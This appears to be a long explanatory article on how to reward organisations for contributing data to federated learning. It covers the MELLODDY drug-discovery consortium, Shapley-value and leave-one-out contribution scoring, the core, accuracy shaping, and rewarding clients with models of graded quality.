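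IncentFedAvg finds the level of participation that clients will settle at, but it does not give them a reason to contribute more. It also keeps sending the model to clients whose contribution has fallen to zero. In most of these tests, the payoff is a weighted sum of everyone's data, so one client's records never make another's less valuable. This rules out the problem of the two hospitals, where B stopped labelling because A's records had already provided most of the improvement in the model.

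One further test does have diminishing returns, along with rivalry so extreme that each client counts every other client's payoff as a loss to itself. Two of the five clients ended up contributing everything they could, and the other three had dropped to zero by about round 1,400. The exact pattern is puzzling because, under the paper's formula, a client gains from contributing more only if its own benefit exceeds the benefits of all the others combined, which can be true of only one client at a time. Still, such strong rivalry could plausibly leave few contributors.

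The second method, FedUCA by Yashwanth and colleagues, changes the model instead of the amount of data. Clients reject any shared model that is less accurate than their own, and the coordinator can adjust how much weight each client's update gets in the average. A client whose patients are unusual may accept a model that gives its update more weight.

To choose the weights, the coordinator needs to know how each client's accuracy depends on its weight. Each client can work this out locally. It knows its current weight, so it subtracts its own contribution from the shared model, adds that contribution back at various weights from 0 to 1, and measures the accuracy of each mixture on data it has held back. Accuracy usually peaks somewhere in the middle. The client fits a simple curve to the results and sends the coordinator the curve's three parameters, along with the lowest accuracy it would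 accept. The coordinator then looks for weights that bring every client up to its minimum, or as close as possible.

Often no single set of weights satisfies everyone. FedUCA therefore computes several sets and gives each client a weighted average of them. Because the curves bend downwards, a client's predicted accuracy at its average weight is at least as high as the average of its predicted accuracies under the separate sets, which provides a small safety margin. If the coordinator still can't satisfy anyone, it picks one client at random and gives it enough weight to stay, so that training continues.

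Yashwanth and colleagues compared the method with ordinary federated averaging on several datasets. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the data split unevenly between clients.

| Method | Accuracy of shared model | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| Federated averaging after five compulsory rounds | 47.7% | not given |
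| FedUCA, one set of weights | 63.8% | 29% |
| FedUCA, five sets of weights | 66.9% | 53% |

Ordinary averaging does little better than the 10% accuracy of guessing. The early shared model is poor, so clients reject it, the coordinator receives fewer updates, and the next model is worse. Making five rounds compulsory recovers much of the lost accuracy, so it is the fairer comparison for a designer who could write a few rounds into a contract. FedUCA beat averaging with compulsory rounds by about 20 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.2 points on one version of a harder, hundred-class task.

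Even with FedUCA, close to half of the clients stayed out in a typical round. The method also gives weight to clients that are hard to satisfy, which may not be the ones that contribute most. A client could ask for a higher minimum than it needs, and Yashwanth and colleagues assume that nobody does. FedUCA looks useful for hospitals with honest staff and unusual patients. It would not help with hospital B, which was happy with the shared model and had no reason to add to it.

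### Ten drug companies and MELLODDY

MELLODDY is probably the largest practical test of a shared model as a reward. Ten competing drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, trained together from June 2019 to May 2022. They aimed to predict from a molecule's structure how it would behave in laboratory tests, called assays, so that chemists could make and test fewer bad candidates.

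*MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 2.6 billion data points on over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays. Most of the data points came from quick screening tests and other supporting data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) reports about 100 million measurements for the main prediction tasks.

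#### How the companies shared a model without sharing their assays

The companies regard their data as trade secrets, and different companies rarely run the same assay in the same way. MELLODDY therefore split each neural network in two. All ten companies trained a common part, the trunk, which turns a description of a molecule into a list of numbers useful for prediction. The final layers, the head, turn those numbers into predictions for a company's own assays. Each company had its own head, which never left the company.

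This arrangement removes much of the worry about helping rivals. A competitor gets a better trunk but does not learn which assays another company runs or their results. The crudest free-riding also becomes less attractive, because a trunk cannot make predictions without a head, and a company needs its own data to train one. A company could still hold back some records from the trunk and use them only to train its own head.

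Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker who saw one company's update to the trunk could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in that company's training data, which might reveal what the company was working on. They rejected differential privacy because it reduced accuracy too much, and instead used secure aggregation to hide which company an update came from. Even then, if one company left partway through, the others could compare the results from before and after it left. They suggested a contract that would allow companies to join or leave only in groups.

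#### What each company gained

All ten companies got better predictions from the shared model than from their own models. Oldenhof and colleagues report typical gains of 4% for classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% for estimating how active they are. The range of molecules for which the model could make confident predictions grew by 10%.

The 4% and 2% improvements are small for a project of this size. They are shares of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the companies' starting scores for classification as 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Closing 4% of the gap would take a company from 0.70 to 0.712. For estimates of activity, the starting scores were 0.3 to 0.4, so closing 2% of the gap would take a company from 0.35 to 0.363.

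These gains may still be worth having. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog review by a former colleague of the project's leader, points out that an interim figure of 5.5% more confident predictions means 55,000 more molecules in a collection of a million. Most of the extra predictions were that a molecule would be inactive, which is less exciting than finding a drug but saves laboratory work. The reviewer also asks why the project did not report enrichment, a measure of how many active molecules appear among the model's top choices, which would have been closer to what a drug company pays for.

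The gains were markedly larger for assays of safety and of how the body absorbs and processes a drug. This would make sense if companies test for much the same things in these areas, because one company's results would then be more useful to another. Heyndrickx and colleagues also found that adding data kept improving the predictions, but by less and less. The two-hospital formula also has diminishing returns, since going from ten to fifteen thousand records adds 3.3 and the next five thousand add only 1.7. A large company that already has a lot of data therefore has the least to gain from its partners.

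It is harder to tell whether large and small contributors gained equally. The published results show that every company improved, but they don't match each company's gain to the amount of data it supplied. *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*, a set of MELLODDY project slides, gives an average gain of 1.63% for one group of assays in the second year's run, with a standard deviation of 0.013 across the ten companies. If that means 1.3 percentage points, the gains varied widely between companies.

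The weighting of the companies could have affected the result in either direction. By default, as in federated averaging, companies with more data had more influence on the trunk. The project also tried more equal weightings, but the default gave a better federated model. Small contributors therefore had the least influence on what the trunk learned, although they had the most to learn from others.

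#### Who paid

The budget was €18.4 million. According to VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform*, the drug companies contributed €10 million, the chip maker Nvidia contributed €120,000, and public grants covered the rest. The drug companies therefore paid an average of €1 million each over three years, compared with €1.84 million each if they had funded the whole platform. Computing in the third year cost about $1.2 million in total, so most of the money went on other things.

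MELLODDY is good evidence that competitors will train together and that each can get a better model that way. Oldenhof and colleagues report that all ten companies meant to use the models in their own work. The project is weaker evidence that the model was enough of a reward, because grants lowered the companies' costs and the companies were also paying to find out whether the method worked. Most of their data came from decades of earlier research, so the project did not test whether they would spend money on new experiments that would benefit rivals.

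Some drug companies are still interested. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes FAITE, a pilot in which five of them are trying federated learning on antibodies and other biological drugs. But BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that although the method is spreading, it cannot make up for an industry-wide shortage of data, such as data on whether drugs work in patients.

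### A check to run before designing any other reward

A coordinator can find out fairly cheaply whether the shared model is enough, with a pilot on a small part of the task:

1. Each client sets aside test data that neither model will see. Near-copies of the training data make any model look good, so MELLODDY kept similar molecules together on one side of the split.
2. Each client trains the best model it can on its own data, with as much effort as it would really make if it stayed out.
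3. The clients train a shared model, and each may adapt it to its own data, for example by fitting its own final layer.
4. Each client compares the two models on its own test data and puts a value on the difference.
5. Each client subtracts its costs of joining, including staff time and any remaining privacy risk.

The test should be run for each client separately. In the invented results below, one percentage point of accuracy is worth €20,000 a year to each hospital, and joining costs each €25,000.

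| Hospital | Own model | Shared model | Value of the gain | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 91% | 92% | €20,000 | −€5,000 |
| Medium | 86% | 90% | €80,000 | +€55,000 |
| Small, unusual patients | 78% | 77% | €0 | −€25,000 |

Only the medium hospital should join, even though the shared model is 1.3 points more accurate on average, which would look like a success in a report to a funder. The large hospital would need another €5,000 a year to join, which the medium one could easily afford. The small hospital would keep using its own model, so it needs a version of the shared model that fits its patients better. Offering it only money would mean paying it to contribute to a model it can't use.

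Putting a value on accuracy is the hardest step. A bank can estimate how much fraud a more accurate model would have stopped, but a hospital may struggle to say what one more correct diagnosis in a hundred is worth. The hospital can instead ask how large the gain would have to be to justify the known costs.

A positive result shows that a client should join, but not that it will contribute fully. To test that, the coordinator can repeat the training without half of one client's data and measure how much worse the shared model becomes for that client. MELLODDY's partners tested other design choices with simulations that took few resources, splitting their own data among several pretend companies, and the same method would work here. If the model becomes only slightly worse for the client, it gives the client little reason to supply the second half, and the coordinator will have to tie some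 of the reward to what each client contributes.

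## Measuring what each client contributed

To tie rewards to contributions, the coordinator needs a contribution score that measures how much each client added to the shared model. Scoring is hard because the clients make the model together, so the value of one client's data depends on what the others supply. A hospital's scans may add a lot if nobody else has similar ones, but very little if another hospital has already supplied the same kind of case.

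Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a model that reads scans, and a software company will pay them €90,000 a year to license it. A and B have 10,000 records each, and their data are nearly identical. C has only 2,000 records, but they include rare cases. The table shows how much the company would pay a year, in thousands of euros, for a model trained by each possible group of hospitals.

| A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
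|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 66 | 84 | 84 | 90 |

The hospitals have to divide 90. If the reward is instead a better model, a share of ownership or an allowance of free predictions, the coordinator still has to decide who gets more.

### Counting records and leaving one hospital out

The simplest rule divides the money in proportion to each client's number of records, which gives A and B about 41 each and C about 8. The coordinator already has the counts because federated averaging uses them as weights. The rule is reasonable when all clients have similar records, but *Measure Contribution of Participants in Federated Learning* (Wang, Dang and Zhou, 2019), an early paper on the problem, objects that a client can supply a lot of data that does little for the model. In the example, C raises the fee by 24 but receives only about 8. C's easiest way to get a larger share would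 be to add ordinary scans, which the federation hardly needs.

Leave-one-out scores a client by how much value the federation would lose without it. Removing A lowers the value from 90 to 84, so A scores 6. B also scores 6, and C scores 24. These scores add up to only 36, leaving 54 not credited to any client. Scaling them to total 90 gives A 15, B 15 and C 60.

A and B score low because each hospital's data can largely replace the other's. If both left, the federation would lose 60, five times the sum of their scores. If their data were exact copies, both would score zero.

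Wang and colleagues proposed a version of leave-one-out that measures how much the model's predictions change when a client's data are missing. Paying clients based on this measure is risky, because a hospital with wrong labels could change the predictions a lot.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different answer in the early 1950s. The hospitals join one at a time, each gets credit for the value it adds on arrival, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all six possible orders. A adds 60 in the two orders where it comes first, 54 in the one where it follows C alone, and 6 in the other three, so its Shapley value is 32. B also gets 32, and C gets 26.

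In general, write v(S) for the value of the model that a group S would train, |S| for the number of clients in S, and n for the number of clients overall. Client i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out client i, including the empty group, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of those groups that are the same size as S. The formula therefore averages what the client adds to groups of each size, and then averages over the sizes. Hospital A adds 60 on its own, an average of 30 when it joins one other hospital (6 with B and 54 with C), and 6 when it joins both. The average of 60, 30 and 6 is again 32.

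The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full model.
- Symmetry: two clients that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Null player: a client that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value is a sum of two parts, such as results on two test sets, each client's score is the sum of its scores on the parts.

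Of the four properties, additivity is the easiest to dispute. In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) see no need for it, since a coordinator could score the whole test set at once. Without additivity, the Shapley value is a sensible choice but not the only fair one, because other rules also satisfy the remaining three properties.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
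| Record count | 41 | 41 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, scaled up to 90 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Shapley value | 32 | 32 | 26 |

The Shapley split looks the most reasonable of these. It pays A and B well for common cases but accounts for the overlap between them. C earns about €13 per record, compared with their €3.20, which gives hospitals a good reason to collect more rare cases. Leave-one-out is still better for finding which single hospital's departure would harm the model most.

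### Cutting the cost

An exact calculation needs the value of every possible group of clients, which means training a model for every group except the empty one. For n clients, that is 2ⁿ − 1 models. Three hospitals need seven, MELLODDY's ten drug companies would have needed 1,023, and 20 clients would need more than a million. Even in simulations, *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) limited its exact calculations to eight clients and ten rounds.

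Sampling reduces the number of groups to evaluate. The coordinator picks some joining orders at random and averages over those, but a small sample can be badly unfair. If it picked only the orders A-B-C and A-C-B, A would get 60 and B would get 6, although their data are nearly identical. Better methods put every client in each position equally often. The orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B do this, giving A 40, B 24 and C 26, which is fairer but still too low for B. According to *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026), the number of evaluations good methods need for n clients grows roughly like n log² n, while the error stays under control. For 20 clients, that could mean hundreds or thousands of evaluations instead of a million.

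Per-round methods avoid the extra training. The coordinator keeps the updates from a real training round and combines them to build the model each group of clients would have produced in that round. It tests these models, calculates each client's Shapley value for the round, and adds up the values over all rounds. This can still require testing up to 2ⁿ models per round, so a popular variant, GTG-Shapley, samples joining orders and skips rounds in which the model barely improved.

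These savings depend on an approximation. Every client starts each round from a model that all the clients have helped train, so B's update in round 50 differs from what B would have sent if A had never joined. *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that many fast estimators rely on aggressive approximations that can make the scores less precise.

The scores that take the least computation use only the updates, not test data. A common one is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the direction of a client's update matches that of the combined update. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Suppose a model has two parameters, A's and B's updates are both (1, 0), and C's is (0, 1). Weighted by record count, the combined update is about (0.91, 0.09). A and B score 0.995 and C scores 0.10, so C would receive about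 4 of the 90, even less than by record count. Cosine similarity rewards clients for agreeing with the majority, so it is a poor way to value rare cases.

### What comparative tests found

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the main scoring rules in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, mostly using eight simulated clients and tabular data such as census and bank records. The true contributions are unknown in such a test, so they removed clients one by one, starting with the highest score, and measured how fast accuracy fell. Accuracy should fall quickly if the rule is good.

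The Shapley value did best overall. When clients differed only in how much data they had, scoring each client by the accuracy of its own model worked almost as well, and leave-one-out was barely better than removing clients at random. Leave-one-out did better when clients had different kinds of cases, because one client could less easily replace another. Per-round methods were much faster than exact Shapley values but relatively weak at finding the top contributors.

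However, which method looks better in the removal test can depend on how many clients are removed. In the three-hospital example, removing clients in the Shapley order (A, then B) lowers the value from 90 to 84 to 30, while removing them in the leave-one-out order (C, then A) lowers it from 90 to 66 to 60. Leave-one-out therefore looks better after one removal, but the Shapley value looks better after two.

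Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, later ran a test with noisy labels, where the right ranking is clearer. They gave five clients similar photographs but replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, from none for the first client to all for the fifth. Under ordinary averaging, a score based on cosine similarity fell steadily from 0.215 for the first client to 0.173 for the fifth. GTG-Shapley gave its highest score, 0.218, to the client with 75% random labels, and its scores varied more between runs than between clients. But even the cosine score would have been a poor basis for payment, because the client with entirely random labels would have received 17% of the money, when an equal share was 20%.

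Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, which tested nine clients with different mixes of cases on three sets of medical images and one of photographs. They compared several scores with exact Shapley values from retrained models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A per-round Shapley method without GTG's shortcuts reached 0.97 to 1.00, and leave-one-out reached 0.48 to 0.75. Cosine similarity's correlation with the per-round Shapley ranking was only 0.00 to 0.21.

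The two results on cosine similarity are consistent if the score is good at spotting bad labels among clients with similar data but bad at comparing clients whose data differ. Chen and colleagues found it a good substitute for accuracy, but they used it to compare the updates of whole groups within a full Shapley calculation. This cut the calculation time on the census data from 33 minutes to 19 seconds. GTG may have performed poorly because of its shortcuts. For a federation of up to about ten organisations, the plain per-round method is currently the best supported by evidence.

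### Whose test set?

Most of these scores depend on a test set that somebody has to choose. Suppose that 66 of the 90 in the example comes from reading common cases and 24 from reading rare ones, and that the model can read rare cases only with C's data. On common cases, C's data are worth 6 alone and add nothing once A or B has joined. By additivity, C's Shapley value is then 2 for common cases plus 24 for rare ones.

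| Test set | C's score | Total value | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cases only | 2 | 66 | 3% |
| Original mix | 26 | 90 | 29% |
| Rare cases count double | 50 | 114 | 44% |

Each hospital's data is the same in all these rows. A and B would prefer test patients like their own, and C would prefer more rare cases. When a customer pays for the model, the customer's mix of cases is a good guide for choosing the test set. Otherwise the hospitals should agree on the test set before training, when they know less about how they will score.

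They also have to agree on what to measure. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored clients separately for their effect on accuracy, on equal treatment of different groups of people, and on resistance to random noise and to deliberate attacks. The scores were largely unrelated, and no client did best on everything. A hospital that adds little accuracy may still make the model fairer to patients the other hospitals rarely see, but it would be paid nothing for that if payment depended only on accuracy.

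If there is no suitable test set, the hospitals could build one from artificial records that each generates from its own data, as Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest. But clients who know the test set can tailor their updates to it, so a coordinator should keep it secret if the scoring method allows.

### Copied data

Record counts are easy to inflate. If A duplicated every record, it would appear to have 20,000 records, and its share of the 90 would rise from 41 to 56 while C's fell from 8 to under 6.

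Chen and colleagues tested this kind of cheating by letting one client copy or invent records amounting to 30% of its data. On average, the client's Shapley value hardly changed, because the extra records did not improve any group's model. Leave-one-out scores were erratic and often rose.

The Shapley value is more vulnerable to a client that signs up twice. Suppose hospitals A and B have interchangeable data, and either alone could train a model worth 60. Each gets 30. If A registers a second client with the same data, each of the three identical clients gets 20, so A collects 40 in total. Pejo notes that clients can also gain by splitting their data, which may make the shared model worse. A hospital or bank would find it hard to pose as two institutions, but a large hospital group could plausibly argue that each of its sites should count separately.

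### Scores that change between runs

The same client with the same data can get quite different scores depending on how the clients' updates are combined. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) reports more than 20,000 simulated federations that used eight ways of combining updates, with per-round Shapley values calculated for three or five clients. In some cases with three clients, changing the method moved a client's share by up to 50% of the total reward.

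The Krum method was clearly the worst. It discards updates that lie far from the others, so it was always likely to distort scores, and a designer can avoid it. But ordinary averaging had problems too. Geimer and colleagues took each client's share of the records as the truth, which is fair here because they had assigned the images at random. On one set of photographs divided very unevenly among clients, the least accurate score was typically about 13 percentage points away from the client's true share, an error of almost €12,000 if there were €90,000 to divide.

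When the clients had nearly equal amounts of data, an equal split was more accurate than the Shapley scores from any of the eight methods. Similar clients may therefore do better to divide the money equally and skip the calculation.

Averaging over many runs makes scores steadier. In *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026), the coordinator picks a method at random in each round, repeats the whole training 30 times and averages the scores. In 85% of scenarios, the result was closer to the clients' shares of the records than an average over the eight separate methods. But steadier scores are not always more accurate. In one setting, the typical variation between runs fell from 0.05 to 0.007, while the distance from the true shares stayed at 0.212. Thirty extra training runs would be hard to justify for a large model unless there is a lot of money to divide.

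### Scoring clients when the server cannot see their updates

With secure aggregation, which MELLODDY and Swift both used, the server can't compute ordinary per-round Shapley values. Computing them requires testing different combinations of client updates, but the server can access the updates only in combined form.

Each client can still do part of the calculation, because it knows its own update. It can subtract that update from the new shared model to see how the others would have done without it, and add it to the old shared model to see how it would have done alone. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose a score called Fair-Private, which averages the client's gains in these two situations and then scales all the scores to add up to the total. In the three-hospital example, A gains 6 as the last to join and 60 as the first, an average of 33. B also averages 33, and C averages 27. Scaled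 to 90, the scores are 31.9, 31.9 and 26.1, almost exactly the Shapley values.

This method needs only a few model tests per client. In the nine-client experiments, its rank correlation with exact Shapley values ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. But each client reports its own results, so a greedy hospital could overstate its gain.

Their alternative, Everybody-Else, scores each client only from the others' reports. For example, B reports how much value the federation has without B, and A and C share the credit. The hospitals would get about 30.5, 30.5 and 29. The rankings were about as accurate as Fair-Private's. No client can raise its own score directly, though it can still lower other clients' scores. But Everybody-Else also gives useless clients credit. In one of their three-client examples, a client that adds nothing to any group receives a quarter of the total. The method therefore suits a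 federation that can keep useless clients out in some other way. If the partners trust each other's reports, Fair-Private is the better fit.

### Why a group may still walk out

Even an exact Shapley split can break up a federation. When B joins A and C, the fee the company pays rises by 6, from 84 to 90, but B receives 32. A's share falls from 57 to 32 and C's from 27 to 26, so together they would receive 84 instead of 58 if they left B out.

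A division is in the core if no group has a reason to leave, because every group receives at least what it could earn by itself. If client i receives xᵢ, the payments have to add up to the full value, and for every group S

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), summing over the clients in S

No division of the 90 meets this condition. The three pairs would need at least 66 + 84 + 84 = 234 in total. That sum counts each hospital twice, so the hospitals would need at least 117 between them.

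When the core is empty, Yan and Procaccia recommend the least core, which makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. Here it gives 33, 33 and 24, with a largest shortfall of 27, only slightly less than the 28 under the Shapley split. The coordinator still needs a contract to keep the hospitals together, because no split gives every group as much as it could get on its own.

Sometimes the core exists but gives nothing to clients whose data is useful. Suppose the model is worth 90 if it is trained on data from C and at least one of A and B, and nothing otherwise. The Shapley values are 15 for A, 15 for B and 60 for C, and A and C could again do better by leaving B out. The only division in the core gives C all 90, because A and B can always undercut each other. This division is stable, but it gives A and B little reason to prepare any data.

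Whether the hospitals sell the model or use it themselves can matter more than the formula. In *Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider federations in which every client gets a copy of the model, and they measure how much better it is than the client's own. Suppose the values in the original table were what each hospital would gain from using a model. With all three hospitals in, A and B each gain 30 over their own models and C gains 60. A and C together gain 90, but would gain only 78 without B. Giving everyone the same model is therefore in the core, as long as joining costs little and the hospitals are not rivals.

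The core can be empty in this setting too, for instance when one client's bad data make the shared model worse. In that case, Ji and colleagues allow each group a small shortfall and choose, from the payments that then qualify, those that let clients gain the least from using false data. They also sample groups to reduce computation, since the core has one condition for each group.

Yan and Procaccia cite behavioural studies in which the core was better than the Shapley value at predicting how people divide money in markets. The evidence from machine learning is less encouraging. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated Yan and Procaccia's experiments and found that the sampled least core was sensitive to the details of the task and difficult to apply. Chen and colleagues found it worse than the Shapley value at identifying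 the strongest contributors, which it isn't meant to do, and also less stable when a client tampered with its data.

The core is probably more useful as a check on a Shapley split than as a replacement for it. A coordinator can list the few groups that could realistically leave and compare each group's payments under the split with what the group would earn on its own. That comparison should allow for how the remaining clients would react. If B were excluded and offered the software company its own model at a low price, A and C might not get their 84.

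## Paying with models of different quality

The three hospitals could not find a stable way to divide the €90,000, because every euro one receives is a euro less for the others. A model does not have to be divided, since the coordinator can give a copy to A without taking anything from B or C. The coordinator also needs no cash to do this, and it can hand out versions of different quality, with the best going to the clients that contribute most.

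Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, give three reasons for rewarding clients with models rather than money. Clients such as hospitals mainly want better predictions. There is often no obvious income to pay them from. And if clients had to pay to join, some with valuable data could not afford it.

Paying clients in models has two drawbacks that paying in cash doesn't. First, if C receives a model worth €10,000 less, nobody else gains that €10,000, whereas cash withheld from C goes to someone else. Second, no client can receive anything better than the full shared model. The large hospital in the earlier pilot refused to join because joining would have cost it €5,000 a year more than it gained from the full model, so no grading rule could have persuaded it.

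### Accuracy shaping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a rule against free-riding, called accuracy shaping, under which a client gets a better model only by supplying more data.

In the two-hospital example, labelling a thousand records costs A €1,000 and B €4,000, so alone A labels ten thousand and B five thousand.

Under accuracy shaping, the coordinator announces its terms before anyone labels anything. A hospital that supplies no more than it would have labelled alone gets a model trained only on its own records. Beyond that point, each extra thousand records raises the value of its model by just over what they cost to label. If A supplies a thousand records and B supplies b thousand, with a and b above those starting points, the models are worth, in thousands of euros and leaving out the tiny bonus,

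A's model = 90 + (a − 10)

B's model = 80 + 4 × (b − 5)

up to the value of the full model, which by the earlier formula is 100 − 100/(a + b). Both hospitals keep labelling until they reach that limit, at a = 16 and b = 9, where all three formulas give 96. Labelling another thousand records would add less than 0.2 to either model. Labelling fewer would cost a hospital slightly more in accuracy than it saved.

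| | A's records | B's records | A's model | B's model | A nets | B nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 10,000 | 5,000 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Same model for both, B stops labelling | 10,000 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Accuracy shaping | 16,000 | 9,000 | 96 | 96 | 80 | 60 |

Both hospitals receive the full model. The coordinator only threatens to give them a worse one, and this works because they believe the threat. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, as the bonus approaches zero, no other rule that clients would accept yields more data.

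As the last two columns show, the hospitals net exactly what they would have netted alone, because the rule makes them spend the whole benefit of cooperating on more labels. If joining costs anything, they should refuse. The rule can be extended to cover a fixed joining cost, but the clients would still gain nothing. The two hospitals that paid 30 per thousand records do even worse. Each could net about 18 with a freely shared model, but under accuracy shaping each would label about 2,700 records and spend the model's entire value of 82 on them.

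Karimireddy and colleagues reply that the people who use the model benefit, and that collecting as much data as possible is arguably best for society in the long run. This is plausible for self-driving cars, since a safer car also protects people who never bought one. It is harder to believe for the two hospitals, because B's last thousand records cost €4,000 and add only about €330 to the combined value of the two models. To justify collecting them, patients would have to gain about €3,700 in benefits that the hospitals had not counted.

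A coordinator can offer clients more generous rewards. If it raises A's reward per thousand records from 1 to 1.5 and B's from 4 to 5, A labels about 13,600 records and B about 8,100. The model is worth 95.4, only 0.6 less than before, and A nets 81.8 and B nets 63.1. A real federation would probably need terms like these to get any clients to join.

The rule also requires the coordinator to know each client's costs, and clients gain by overstating them. If A claimed to pay 4 per thousand records, it could get a model worth 94 by labelling only about 8,500 records, and would net 85.6 instead of 80. Karimireddy and colleagues have a version for costs that nobody can check, but it has to leave clients some benefit in return for reporting their costs honestly. Both versions treat all records as equally useful and assume the coordinator knows how accuracy grows with data.

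### Grading by Shapley value

Sim and colleagues take each client's data as given and ask what quality of model it deserves. If φᵢ is client i's Shapley value, φ* is the highest Shapley value of any client, and v(N) is the value of the full model, client i receives a model worth

rᵢ = (φᵢ / φ*)^ρ × v(N)

The coordinator chooses ρ between 0 and 1. When ρ is 1, model values are proportional to Shapley values, and when it is 0, everyone gets the full model. In the three-hospital example, the Shapley values were 32, 32 and 26. Suppose the full model is now worth 90 to each hospital that uses it.

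| ρ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

With the same figures, no division of money was stable, but paying with models is stable even at ρ = 1. A and C could train a model worth 84 without B, and C would prefer it to the model worth 73 that it receives now. A would refuse, because the value of its own model would fall from 90 to 84.

Strict proportionality (ρ = 1) can still drive a client away. In an example from Sim and colleagues, two clients could train models worth 7 and 5 alone, or one worth 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so at ρ = 1 the weaker client gets a model worth 3/5 of 8, or 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could get alone. Lowering ρ to 0.92 raises that to 5. Sometimes ρ has to fall further to stop a group from leaving. In one of their tests, client 1 had data across the whole range of an important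 variable, while clients 2 and 3 each had half the range. Clients 2 and 3 could train a good model together without client 1, so the coordinator had to lower ρ until client 3's model was as good as that one.

To avoid arguments over a test set, Sim and colleagues value data by information gain, which is how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. But in the kind of regression model they use, with its settings fixed, the score depends on which cases a client measured and not on the results it recorded, so invented results would score as well as real ones. Sim and colleagues assume that clients are honest.

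They lower the quality of a client's model by adding random noise to the other clients' results before training it. They leave the client's own data clean so that the client gains nothing by retraining the model on them afterwards. But the method requires a trusted party to collect everybody's data, which federated learning is supposed to avoid. They tested the rule mostly with three simulated clients, on data that included records of 442 diabetes patients and California house prices. Clients usually predicted better than they could alone, though on those two datasets they did worse in about 15% of cases.

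The rule is better at dividing rewards among clients that already have data than at getting them to collect more. *Mechanisms for Data Sharing in Collaborative Causal Inference* (2024), which concerns clients who want to estimate causes and effects, combines the rule with accuracy shaping. It finds that clients then no longer collect as much data as possible, because those with valuable data get good estimates sooner and have less reason to continue. A designer therefore has to decide whether fairness or collecting more data is more important.

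### Sparser updates for weaker contributors

Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2021), keep the data at home and grade clients in every round. The coordinator scores each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the combined update, and averages these scores over the rounds so that one bad round matters little. It then sends each client the combined update with some of the entries set to zero, starting with the smallest. If rᵢ is client i's score, the share of entries it keeps is

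tanh(β × rᵢ) / (the highest such value among the clients)

The tanh function rises almost linearly at first and then flattens out, so a larger β gives weak clients more of the update. With a very large β, every client gets the full update.

In one test, five clients had 600 handwritten digits each, and three of them had some labels replaced at random.

| Client | Random labels | Average score | Entries withheld |
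|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.194 | 35% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.088 | 68% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.043 | 83% |
| 4 | none | 0.331 | 4% |
| 5 | none | 0.342 | 1% |

These differences are much larger than in the earlier test of cosine scores by Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, probably because Xu and colleagues also use the scores as weights in the next average. A client with bad labels loses influence, so the next combined update is even less similar to that client's own update.

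Cosine scores already undervalue a client with rare cases, and the same feedback could make this worse. If A's and B's updates always point in one direction and C's point at a right angle to it, C's score under equal weights starts at half of A's. C then gets half of A's weight in the next average, which pushes its score down towards a quarter of A's. This continues until C has almost no influence and receives almost nothing. Real updates change direction during training, so the outcome need not be this bad. In a test with three clients, the method at first undervalued the client whose data covered the most classes, but soon corrected this.

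Xu and colleagues tested the method with 5 to 20 clients on digits, small photographs and two collections of film reviews. They compared it with federated averaging and several fairness methods, including one that calculates Shapley values from test accuracy. When ten clients held different numbers of digit classes, average accuracy was 75%, compared with 53% for both federated averaging and clients working alone. On one of the film-review collections, it was 35% compared with 33%. Scoring took at most 0.4 times as long as training, while the Shapley method took up to 141 times as long.

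Xu and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come from how their method weights the clients. This seems more likely than withholding part of an update making models better, and it fits the finding that changing β from 1 to 2 made little difference to accuracy. A coordinator could therefore try the weighting and still send everyone the full update.

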